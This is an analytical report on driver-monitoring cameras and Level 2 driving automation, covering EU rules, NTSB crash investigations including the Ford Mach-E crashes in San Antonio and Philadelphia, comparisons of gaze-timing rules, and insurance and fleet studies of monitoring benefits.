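Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the EU have had to include a system that tracks the driver's gaze. Both EU rules allow the system to continuously record and retain only the data it needs to function, within a "closed-loop system". Under the distraction rule, the system may not use biometric data to identify anyone, but it may use camera images for other purposes. The parent law, Regulation 2019/2144, also requires carmakers to delete the data immediately after processing and prohibits them from making the data available to third parties.

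Carscoops reports that, according to privacy advocates, no independent audit checks whether carmakers comply with the data clause. The rules partly support this. Laboratories must test warnings and check documents on sensors, thresholds and displays, but neither annex requires carmakers to provide evidence of where the data go. A carmaker could therefore breach the data clause and still pass every test required for approval. The Commission could reply that EU data protection law also applies and that its regulators can investigate and fine carmakers, but those regulators would first have to learn of a problem.

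The only specific allegation concerns Volvo, which reportedly said that it processes driver-monitoring data in real time on secure external servers. Carscoops took this from the newsletter Risky Business, which cited the Belgian broadcaster VRT. If the report is accurate, the practice is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "closed loop". But the Commission did not define the term in either annex, and a carmaker might argue that servers under its own control are part of the loop. The report is also third-hand and does not specify which data Volvo sends, which matters because a stream of face video would be far more intrusive than a count of warnings.

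Better monitoring may increase the tension between monitoring and privacy. Euro NCAP lets carmakers detect impairment by comparing a driver with a baseline from earlier trips, which would help with the large differences between people that have caused problems for both drowsiness and workload detectors. This requires the car to keep data on the driver's behaviour between trips and establish who is driving. It could use a phone key or a chosen profile instead of facial recognition, and store the baseline on board. That would probably satisfy the EU's wording, but the baseline would still be a record of how someone drives, which an insurer or a court might want to see.

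Complaints about false alarms are more common and less well documented. Carscoops cites reviewers whose cars misidentified ordinary blinking and head movements as drowsiness. The 50-millisecond tolerance in the distraction rule makes a warning more likely, because it keeps the timer running when the driver's gaze briefly leaves the monitored area. Carscoops incorrectly presents it as a protection against false alarms.

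Some alerts that annoy drivers will be correct. Based on the alert rates that Han and colleagues calculated, an accurate EU warning should sound perhaps twice an hour for a typical driver on similar roads, and less often in town, where the time limit for looking down is longer. A driver who hears one every few minutes is either looking down unusually often or getting false alarms. Carmakers could resolve the question by publishing alert rates from their fleets, but neither EU rule requires them to. Irritated drivers can switch the distraction warning off at the start of every trip.

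## Crash and defect investigations

Two American agencies investigate crashes of cars that were steering themselves. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs individual crashes and makes recommendations that carmakers and regulators don't have to follow. NHTSA looks for defects across all cars of a type and can force a recall. Nearly all the evidence linking where Level 2 drivers last looked to fatal crashes comes from these agencies' files. The sample is small and biased, because investigators choose crashes in which people died and don't hear about drivers who looked up at an alert and braked. The cases show ways that monitoring can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

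### Steering torque at Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry that was crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. It was the first fatal Level 2 crash that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected steering torque from the driver for only 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which mainly concerns two later crashes. Torque sensors can miss a light grip, so the driver may have held the wheel for much longer, but the car kept driving with almost no evidence that he was paying attention.

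On 23 March 2018, another Tesla steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a motorway barrier, killing its driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. The torque readings were much better than in the earlier crash. According to the NTSB's 2018 preliminary report, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the last minute, though not in the last six seconds. A driver can therefore satisfy a torque sensor for more than half of a minute in which he pays little attention to the road.

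After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to sense driver engagement, and it repeated the request after Mountain View. It now rates five of their responses acceptable and one unacceptable. The NTSB listed inattention or distraction from over-reliance on automation among the probable causes of every earlier Level 2 crash it investigated. Except at Mountain View, it inferred this mostly from the driver's failure to react to an obvious hazard. Volvo's test-track experiments weaken that inference, because drivers in them hit obstacles they were looking at. Without gaze data, investigators can't tell whether a driver looked away or looked at the hazard and waited.

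### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Level 4 prototypes killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's in-car camera recorded the operator looking down for about five of the six seconds before impact, and the NTSB concluded in 2019 that a show on her phone had distracted her.

Nobody saw this as it happened. Managers could watch the recordings afterwards but rarely did, and no software warned the operator. A live monitor using the EU's 3.5-second limit would have alerted her about 2.5 seconds before impact. At roughly 65 km/h, that would have left about 45 metres, just enough to stop if she reacted quickly and braked hard.

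The NTSB cited the operator's inattention as the main cause of the crash and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing cause. Some months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which removed the only real-time check on the operator. Recordings that nobody reviews can help investigators after a crash, but they do little to keep operators watching the road.

### Tesla's 2023 recall and the inquiry into it

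In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its cars on American roads, to make drivers pay more attention when using Autopilot, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot crashes since 2021. Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings, extra checks when the driver switches Autopilot on, and suspension of the feature after repeated inattention.

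NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla in April 2024. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been in view for at least 5 seconds, and in 19 of those for at least 10. The agency judged Tesla's driver monitoring too weak for such a permissive system.

In the same month, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Tesla had reported 20 more crashes since the update, and NHTSA's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. The crashes are weak evidence that the recall failed, because a fleet of 2 million cars will keep having crashes even if monitoring improves a great deal. To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would need the distance driven with Autopilot on. NHTSA was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This is a stronger reason to doubt the recall, because the drivers who most need a safeguard are the most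 likely to undo it.

### San Antonio

The 2026 investigation centred on two crashes involving Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E, which has a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's head and eyes. Both drivers were using BlueCruise in its hands-free mode. Ford counts a driver as distracted after 5 continuous seconds of looking away. The car then gives a warning with a chime, but delays the chime by 3 seconds if the driver is looking at the instruments. If the driver still doesn't look at the road, the alerts grow stronger and the car eventually brakes to a crawl or a stop. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds normally resets the timer.

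At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), about 5 mph over the limit. Neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda had been in clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

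The Ford's driver, aged 44, told police that he was following directions to a charging station. He later told Ford that he had been "definitely paying attention to the road", though he might have glanced at the centre screen. The NTSB could check this against two sets of data. Ford's wireless data showed that the car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. The monitoring module had stored the last 5 seconds in detail:

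| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for 1 second out of 5. The system gave no alert in that time and classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The module sampled his gaze five times a second, so each measured time could be off by about 0.2 seconds.

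The camera also saved one picture, taken 2 seconds before impact, in which the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. According to the gaze data, he was looking at the centre screen at that moment. Looking down lowers the eyelids, so the picture alone does not show that he was drowsy. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

The second alert deserves more attention than the missing third one because it warned the driver to look up while he still had room to stop. It came 8 seconds before impact, when the Honda was about 267 metres ahead. A driver who took 2 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 125 metres to stop.

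One likely reason is that he could not have learned much from a brief look at that distance. Traffic was light, and a driver on an open motorway does not expect a stationary car. The NTSB considers the growth of the Honda's image the main cue that it was stationary. A common estimate is that people notice such growth once it reaches about 0.003 radians per second. If $W$ is the width of the car ahead, $v$ the closing speed and $d$ the distance, the image grows at about $Wv/d^2$. For a car 1.7 metres wide and a closing speed of 33.4 metres per second, this passes the threshold at about 140 metres, or 4 seconds before impact. By then the driver was looking mostly at the screen again. To benefit from the alert, he would have had to keep watching the road for several seconds, which a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds does not require.

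Laboratory work that the NTSB cites supports the same conclusion. People can recognise a sudden hazard in less than half a second when half the scenes contain one, but they missed 57% of the hazards in brief clips when only 1% of scenes contained one. A 0.4-second glance is therefore poor evidence that a driver on a quiet motorway is supervising.

### The same five seconds under four rules

The San Antonio data allow a comparison of Ford's timer with three other rules. The EU's distraction warning times single looks away from the road, Euro NCAP counts glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and AttenD uses a buffer that drains while the driver looks away and refills while they look back.

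The comparison assumes that the centre screen counts as off the road under every rule, that the gaze data are exact, and that each warning comes as soon as the rule's limit is reached. AttenD uses its published settings of a 2-second buffer and a 0.1-second delay before the buffer refills. The EU rule covers only the area well below the driver's eye level, so the top of a tall screen might fall outside it. All four rules reset 5 seconds before impact, so the driver must have looked at the road for at least 2.1 seconds after the second alert.

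| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Current look away (Ford, EU) | Total time away (Euro NCAP) | AttenD buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | Reset | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s | Empty from 2.3 s before impact |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | Reset | 3.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | Empty again from 0.9 s before impact |
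| 0.2 to 0 | Road | Reset | 4.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Warning due at | | 5 s (Ford), 3.5 s (EU) | 10 s | 0 s |

Only AttenD would have warned him. His longest look away lasted 1.6 seconds, less than a third of Ford's limit and less than half of the EU's. His looks away totaled 4 seconds, well below Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds.

AttenD would have warned the driver when the Honda was 77 metres away, too close for him to stop. If he had reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked at about 1 g, he would have hit the Honda at roughly 88 km/h instead of 120. If he had reacted in 2 seconds, he would have hit it at about 109 km/h. He might have swerved instead, as the woman ahead had done, though she had more room.

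The assumption of a fresh start is the weakest, because there are no data on where the driver looked between the second alert and the last 5 seconds. If he looked up only briefly, AttenD's buffer was not full and would have run out more than 2.3 seconds before impact. Euro NCAP's count would change more, because it resets only after 2 seconds of looking at the road. Without such a reset, it would also include the long look away that set off the second alert, which lasted at least 5 seconds and possibly 8. If that look lasted 5 seconds, the count would reach at least 9 seconds by impact, and if it lasted 8, the count would pass 10 seconds about 2.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this includes all of the look that ended with the first alert, most of which happened more than 30 seconds before the crash.

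The rules would also have triggered warnings at different points in the long look. Suppose the look had lasted 5 seconds when Ford's alert came, 8 seconds before impact. The EU's limit would have triggered a warning 1.5 seconds earlier, and Euro NCAP's limit for a single long look 1 to 2 seconds earlier. AttenD would have warned him at least 3 seconds earlier, with the Honda about 370 metres ahead. An earlier warning would have helped only if he had then kept his eyes on the road, so the main advantage of a buffer is that it requires a longer look at the road after the alert. The buffer takes 2.1 seconds of looking at the road to refill completely, about ten times as long as Ford's reset.

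AttenD is sensitive enough that, on streets with junctions, it would probably sound for looks inside the car at least as often as a simple 2-second timer, which by Han and colleagues' figures means about once every three minutes. The crash shows that a timer on single looks can classify a driver as attentive while he spends four fifths of his time looking at a screen, but one crash cannot show that the extra warnings are worthwhile.

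### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the Hyundai's driver had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). As in San Antonio, neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved.

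Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car warned the 23-year-old driver to look at the road. Throughout the last 5 seconds, the system recorded her gaze as on the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. All four rules in the San Antonio comparison would also have classified her as attentive, because each starts with the direction of gaze.

The picture from 2 seconds before impact shows the driver upright with her eyes open, her arms on the steering wheel and her left hand around a dark object with rounded corners. The NTSB thinks the object was probably a phone. Investigators never had access to her phone, and her records show no call or text at that moment, but she could have been using another app.

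On 21 November 2024, investigators tested how the system would have classified the driver's gaze. At a Ford site in Michigan, they seated a man of similar height in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the picture of the driver, and recorded the gaze zone the system assigned. When he looked at markers just below the windscreen, the system correctly classified him as looking at the instruments in nearly every case. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, it classified him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

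The mistake happens because the software's map of the cabin does not include the phone, not because the eye tracking is imprecise. Ford's camera has a maximum gaze error of 4.1°. The camera sits below and in front of the phone and faces the driver, so it can't capture most of an object above the wheel. Sharper images from the same position would not solve the problem, but software might recognise the hand posture, or a second camera might capture the phone. The test used one man in a stationary car, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often it happens with other drivers and seats.

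Whether the phone caused the crash is less certain. The NTSB used a hospital test taken 3.5 hours later to estimate that the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal standard of 0.08. A second test found THC, the active ingredient of cannabis. A drunk driver can look at the road and still miss a stopped car. The NTSB blamed alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, together with distraction, over-reliance and speeding, and did not try to determine how much each contributed. According to Newsday (2026), prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and no trial date had been set by late March 2026.

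Ford designed its camera to detect only distraction, so it could not have detected that the driver had been drinking. The car's separate drowsiness warning relies on variations in steering, so it works only when the driver steers. In hands-free mode, the Mach-E's only check on whether the driver was sober or awake was the direction of her gaze.

### Why the cars did not brake

Better driver monitoring might have returned either driver's attention to the road, but a car that recognised the obstacle would not have needed the driver to react. Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both Mach-Es. Data from the San Antonio car's monitoring module show that the car never requested emergency braking. Another module should have stored what the radar and forward camera detected, but it recorded nothing. Ford suggested a loss of power as the reason, though the car's hazard lights were still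 flashing when the police arrived.

In Philadelphia that module did work. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars, and the module was probably still tracking the Genesis 1.8 seconds before impact. It first registered the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, while braking requires a 5. It requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

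Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of radar and camera systems to brake for a stationary car at night at motorway speed. Radar returns from bridges and signs can look like a parked car, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. For the same reason, Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore vehicles it has never detected moving when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). Hands-free BlueCruise works up to 80 mph (129 km/h). Both crashes happened between those speeds, where only the driver or emergency braking could prevent a collision with a stopped vehicle, and Ford did not expect emergency braking to work in such conditions. The owner's manual has general warnings but does not mention the 65 mph limit.

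This changes what a driver monitor has to achieve. Adaptive cruise control may make looking away less dangerous when the car ahead slows down, but at 120 km/h the Ford did not help the driver when the car ahead had been stationary since it came into view.

A US standard will require automatic emergency braking on new cars from September 2029. Cars must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must at least start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites estimates that the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. The standard sets no minimum speed reduction above 62 mph, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

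The NTSB also estimates that, at the posted limit, the Philadelphia driver would have had a clear line of sight to the Hyundai for nearly 8 seconds instead of 5. Ford offers a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the limit, but BlueCruise doesn't require it, and drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The driver was not using this feature, because her car was going faster than 65 mph, the highest speed the feature would have allowed there.

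The Honda driver killed in San Antonio had a blood alcohol level of about 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the legal limit, which may explain why his car was stopped in the lane. Police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking. Investigators could not determine whether the Honda had also broken down or how visible its lights were to other road users. The woman who avoided it remembered no lights, but a bulb from the wreck showed that a brake or parking light was on at impact.

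### Findings, recommendations and Ford's position

The NTSB (2026) announced its findings on 31 March. It concluded that over-reliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, and that Ford's monitoring was ineffective because brief looks at the road reset its timer and because it did not distinguish the road from an object in front of the road. In letters of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations:

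| Addressee | What the NTSB asks for |
|---|---|
| Ford | Monitoring in new cars that warns about short glances that add up, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and repeats its alerts soon enough to keep looks away short |
| Ford | BlueCruise that runs only with emergency braking on and limits how far drivers can exceed the speed limit |
| NHTSA | A requirement for the same kind of monitoring in every new car capable of Level 2 |
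| NHTSA | Recording of alerts, faults and the use of automation in every such car |
| NHTSA | Automatic notice to the carmaker after a crash that it must report |
| Department of Transportation | Guidelines for the design of Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds |

The NTSB also repeated an earlier request that NHTSA require technology to detect drunk drivers.

The NTSB first made a request on monitoring in 2020, after the Mountain View crash, when it asked NHTSA and SAE International to write a performance standard together. SAE International never replied, and NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that it had enough expertise to write one alone. The new request instead asks NHTSA for a binding rule.

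The recommendation does not set a numerical threshold. It calls on Ford to warn about short glances "over a prolonged period of time", and a count like Euro NCAP's would meet that description. But such a count might well not have triggered a warning in San Antonio, where a 2-second buffer would have. The recommendation also covers only new vehicles, so it would not change the cars already on the road.

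The two requests about data address difficulties in detecting and investigating these crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Investigators could read the monitoring module only with Ford's help and a tool that is not for sale. Without the module's data, neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined that BlueCruise was on, and there would be no record of the San Antonio driver's glances. Other fatal crashes in Level 2 cars may look like ordinary rear-end collisions because investigators lack such data.

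Before the findings, Ford told investigators that its handling of stationary vehicles was consistent with the rest of the industry, given the risk of false braking. Ford generally says that BlueCruise is not autonomous and that the car monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, Newsday reported. The NTSB asked Ford and both government bodies to state within 90 days what they would do.

The NTSB considers the combination of camera and torque sensing an improvement over torque sensing alone, and it approves of Ford's decision to allow hands-free driving only on mapped motorways. Ford's monitoring also came close to meeting the IIHS requirements. Although the system does well by industry standards, it still classified these two drivers as attentive. Drivers remain legally responsible, but that does not justify counting a 0.2-second look as supervision.

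Some critics blame hands-free driving itself. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Newsday that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too. The San Antonio driver's hands were off the wheel and the Philadelphia driver was resting her forearms on it, but neither detail shows that requiring drivers to hold the wheel would have helped.

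NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after these crashes. In January 2025 it moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers about 129,000 Mach-Es.

### Sleeping drivers and add-on devices in 2026

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the Transportation Secretary to act on the misuse of Tesla's systems. He cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when the cabin camera has a poor view of the driver.

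Posted videos of drivers who appear to be asleep suggest that some Teslas do not respond in time. Sleep should be the easiest state for a cabin camera to detect, because the eyes stay shut. The videos are weak evidence of how many Teslas respond too late, however. A short clip may end before the car's alerts begin, and viewers can't tell which software the car was running or, in some cases, whether the person was really asleep. The number of videos also depends on how many people film and post them. Some drivers deliberately deceive the monitor, so a car can record its driver as attentive when they are not.

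NHTSA has two further investigations of Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving. One, which it stepped up in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system fails to warn drivers when poor visibility impairs it. The other covers 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations and crashes. Both are mainly about how the car drives, but a failure to warn is also a problem for supervision, because a driver has no reason to expect that the system can no longer detect what lies ahead.

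On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into an aftermarket device sold by the American company comma.ai. Owners mount the $999 device on the windscreen and connect it to the car's electronics. Its open-source software, openpilot, then steers the car and in some models also controls its speed. More than 30,000 American drivers use it, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*. NHTSA has reports of five crashes, which killed three people and injured 11 others, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. In at least some of them, according to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*, the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane, as the two Fords did.

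Comma's devices use a camera to check the driver for distraction and drowsiness, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). The company tells users they must always be able to take over immediately, and warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its system's performance. One of the two fatal crashes appears to be a collision in Louisiana in February 2026, in which a Toyota hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.

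The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outside developers had modified. Such developers can change how the software monitors the driver, so a test of comma's own version would not establish what the Toyota's driver experienced. NHTSA can ask comma to change its product, but it is less clear whom it could ask to correct a modified version.

Even the device's role in these crashes is uncertain. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade magazine 汽车商业评论, points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car, and that in some models openpilot only steers while the factory cruise control does the braking. NHTSA will therefore have to establish for each crash which system was in control as well as what the driver was doing. The NTSB wants carmakers to close this gap in the data, and an add-on device widens it because the car's own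 recorders were not built to register the device.

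## Crash statistics, fleet trials and benefit estimates

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of crash rates between otherwise identical cars with and without a camera-based DMS for Level 2 drivers, which would directly test whether monitoring prevents crashes. Researchers have instead measured the crash rates of cars that offer Level 2, counted how often truck drivers close their eyes for too long, and forecast how many crashes monitoring would prevent if it worked as well as they assume.

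### Insurance claims and crash rates of Level 2 cars

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compares how often the owners of different cars make insurance claims. In 2021 it studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than those without. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. The BMWs with collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, with no further reduction from BMW's Level 2 system.

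Insurers' data don't show where a crash happened, so thousands of car park scrapes could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, looked for one in police reports from 17 US states. She counted only crashes that Level 2 might prevent, in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally, and used odometer readings to measure distance driven. She compared cars with Level 2 to cars that had only the matching crash avoidance feature (emergency braking or lane departure prevention). A rate ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile.

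| Cars and crash type | Rate ratio on motorways (95% interval) | Rate ratio on roads with limits up to 35 mph (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

In the first column, the rate of these crashes is a quarter lower for cars with Nissan's system, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. The difference is at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use Level 2 and Nissan's lane centring works only behind another car. Headlights may be one factor, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark.

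The slow-road check is inconclusive because Cicchino had only each car's total mileage. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer slow-road crashes and more motorway crashes per total mile, regardless of any effect from the automation. The real motorway benefit could then be larger than it appears. Cicchino concluded that there is no convincing evidence that Level 2 prevents crashes, which leaves open the possibility that it prevents some.

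Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar. The 13% to 25% drop may therefore come from the emergency braking rather than the cruise control.

The benefit of even an effective Level 2 system would be hard to detect in such data. Cicchino calculated that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were of these types and happened on interstates. If drivers used Level 2 for 40% of their interstate driving and it prevented half of these crashes while it was on, total crashes would fall by about 1.2%. Many owners use it far less, and 28% of owners of GM cars with Super Cruise never switched it on.

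None of these studies isolates the effect of driver monitoring, because every car with Level 2 came with its maker's choice of monitoring. In these early systems, that meant requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A ratio near 1 could mean that neither the automation nor the monitoring has any effect, or that the automation makes drivers inattentive and the monitoring compensates.

### Studies that come closer to the monitor

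The nearest thing to a separate estimate comes from HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025). Mazda sold some cars with a package of emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane departure prevention, and others with the same package plus Driver Attention Alert, which suggests a break when the driver seems tired or inattentive. HLDI compared both groups with Mazdas that had none of these features:

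| Package | Claims for damage to the insured car | Claims for damage to others' property |
|---|---|---|
| Without Driver Attention Alert | 16% fewer | 30% fewer |
| With Driver Attention Alert | 13% fewer | 23% fewer |

The alert therefore brought no visible benefit. It is unlikely to have caused extra crashes, so the gap probably reflects random error and differences between the cars and their owners. HLDI suggests that the alert is active too rarely to matter. It starts only after about 20 minutes at 65 to 140 km/h and needs clear lane markings. It also judges the driver from a road-facing camera, so the result is weak evidence about driver-facing cameras.

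HLDI's other Mazda results suggest caution about differences of this size. Cars with a head-up display, which projects the speed and warnings onto the windscreen, had 3% to 9% fewer claims, depending on the type of claim. HLDI thinks drivers may benefit from not having to look down, which would indirectly support keeping eyes on the road. But cars that display recognised traffic signs had 6% more claims for damage to others' property, and the sign display is unlikely to have caused the increase.

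Subaru's DriverFocus, which watches the driver's face, would be a better system to study because it works without any automation, so its effect would not be mixed up with that of lane centring. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), 87% of nearly 3,500 owners said they kept it on for most or all drives, and 64% of those who used it agreed that it made them safer drivers. Most also reported false alarms, though some of these came when they were looking at the navigation screen, which is what the system is meant to detect. The high rate of use matters because a DMS cannot prevent crashes when it is switched off. Drivers' beliefs about their own safety are much weaker evidence than a comparison of insurance claims, which has yet to follow.

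In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, a joint project of the University of Michigan and GM, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues followed 5,829 customer-owned cars for ten months by wireless link. The cars had GM's Super Cruise and a face camera. Drivers covered 2.8 million miles with Super Cruise on, and none of the cars sent an automatic crash notification. This offers only limited reassurance, because a study covering this distance would record no such crashes about a quarter of the time even if they happened once every two million miles.

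LeBlanc and colleagues matched drives by the same car on the same stretch of road and found 37% fewer hard-braking events with Super Cruise on in typical free-flowing traffic. However, drivers choose when to switch it on and may have chosen easier moments. The reduction may also come from the cruise control alone.

The same data show how drivers responded to the monitor. Reminders to pay attention appeared in 49% of the periods of use, and in 90% of these cases the driver responded before the car asked them to take over. The car issued 248,883 takeover requests, for inattention and many other reasons, and 2.1% of them went on to the stage that locks the driver out for the rest of the trip. In 19 cases the car stopped in its lane. Most drivers evidently respond, but the data cannot show how many would have looked up without a reminder.

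Carmakers could separate the effect of driver monitoring from that of the automation fairly cheaply. A manufacturer that updates its cars wirelessly could send a stricter alert strategy to a random half of them first and compare crashes over the following year. Because the update would be assigned at random, neither headlights nor driving habits could explain a difference in crashes.

### Fatigue alarms in trucks

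Trucking companies, unlike carmakers, have tested cameras by recording drivers before turning the alarms on. Seeing Machines, which sells the Guardian monitor, summarizes the best-known trial in *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025). Michael Fitzharris of Monash University in Melbourne and three colleagues published the trial's results in 2017. One of them, Mike Lenné, is now an executive at Seeing Machines.

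Cameras in an Australian truck fleet first recorded fatigue events without alerting the drivers. The device then began to sound an alarm and vibrate when it detected an event. In the next stage, staff at a monitoring centre also informed the company, whose managers contacted the driver. In a later paper, *Safety Use Case Analysis and Likely Benefits of DMS*, Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues report that, compared with the silent period, fatigue events fell by 66% with the alarms alone and by 95% with the managers' feedback added.

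The first figure is more relevant to private cars, whose drivers have no manager to order a break or change the next day's shift. The second suggests that much of the benefit in trucks comes from what the employer does with the information. The size of each step is uncertain because the steps came one after another and other changes in the fleet could have contributed.

Smaller and later trials also found benefits, but their results vary widely. *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016) followed 49 trucks at three South African companies for five months, with staff checking each event on video. Fitzharris and colleagues also describe an Australian trial in which 21 drivers had 55% fewer fatigue events and 48% less hard braking with alarms on. In a 22-month study of 373 van drivers in Ireland, warnings cut distraction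 events by more than half for about half of the drivers but had little effect on phone use or tired driving, two of the main targets of monitoring.

The Australian truck regulator's *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (NHVR, 2020) described the evaluation of fatigue and distraction detection devices as still at an early stage. It also reported that most drivers preferred devices that flag unsafe events to continuous surveillance. The European Road Safety Observatory (ERSO, 2021) called new vehicle technologies against fatigue promising but said their overall effects were unknown.

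### Why fewer fatigue events may not mean fewer crashes

A fatigue event in these trials is typically a microsleep or long eyelid closure that the camera detects. The same device therefore alerts drivers and measures the effect of the alerts. If drivers respond by wearing dark glasses or turning their faces away, the count falls even though they are no more awake. Checking the events on video removes false alarms but does not find events that the camera missed. Laboratory work has also shown that some tired people drive badly with their eyes open.

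Events also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose 95 of 100 events are eye closures of about a second on empty, straight roads, and the other five are long closures that account for nearly all the crashes. Alarms that eliminated 66 of the short closures and none of the long ones would cut events by 66% but leave crashes almost unchanged. Safety managers have often relied on the "Heinrich triangle", the idea that reducing minor incidents reduces serious ones in proportion, but critics in industrial safety now consider it overstated.

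Drivers may also keep driving because they have the alarm. A trucker who would have stopped at midnight may carry on until it sounds. Events per hour could then fall while the hours of tired driving rise. Alarms could also reduce tired driving, since a driver who stops for the night after an alarm avoids all the events that would have followed.

Researchers count events instead of crashes because crashes are rare. In a before-and-after study with the same distance driven in both periods, a fleet needs roughly 350 crashes in the first period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall. If cameras halved crashes, about 50 would be enough. Forty-nine trucks over five months will have far fewer crashes than that.

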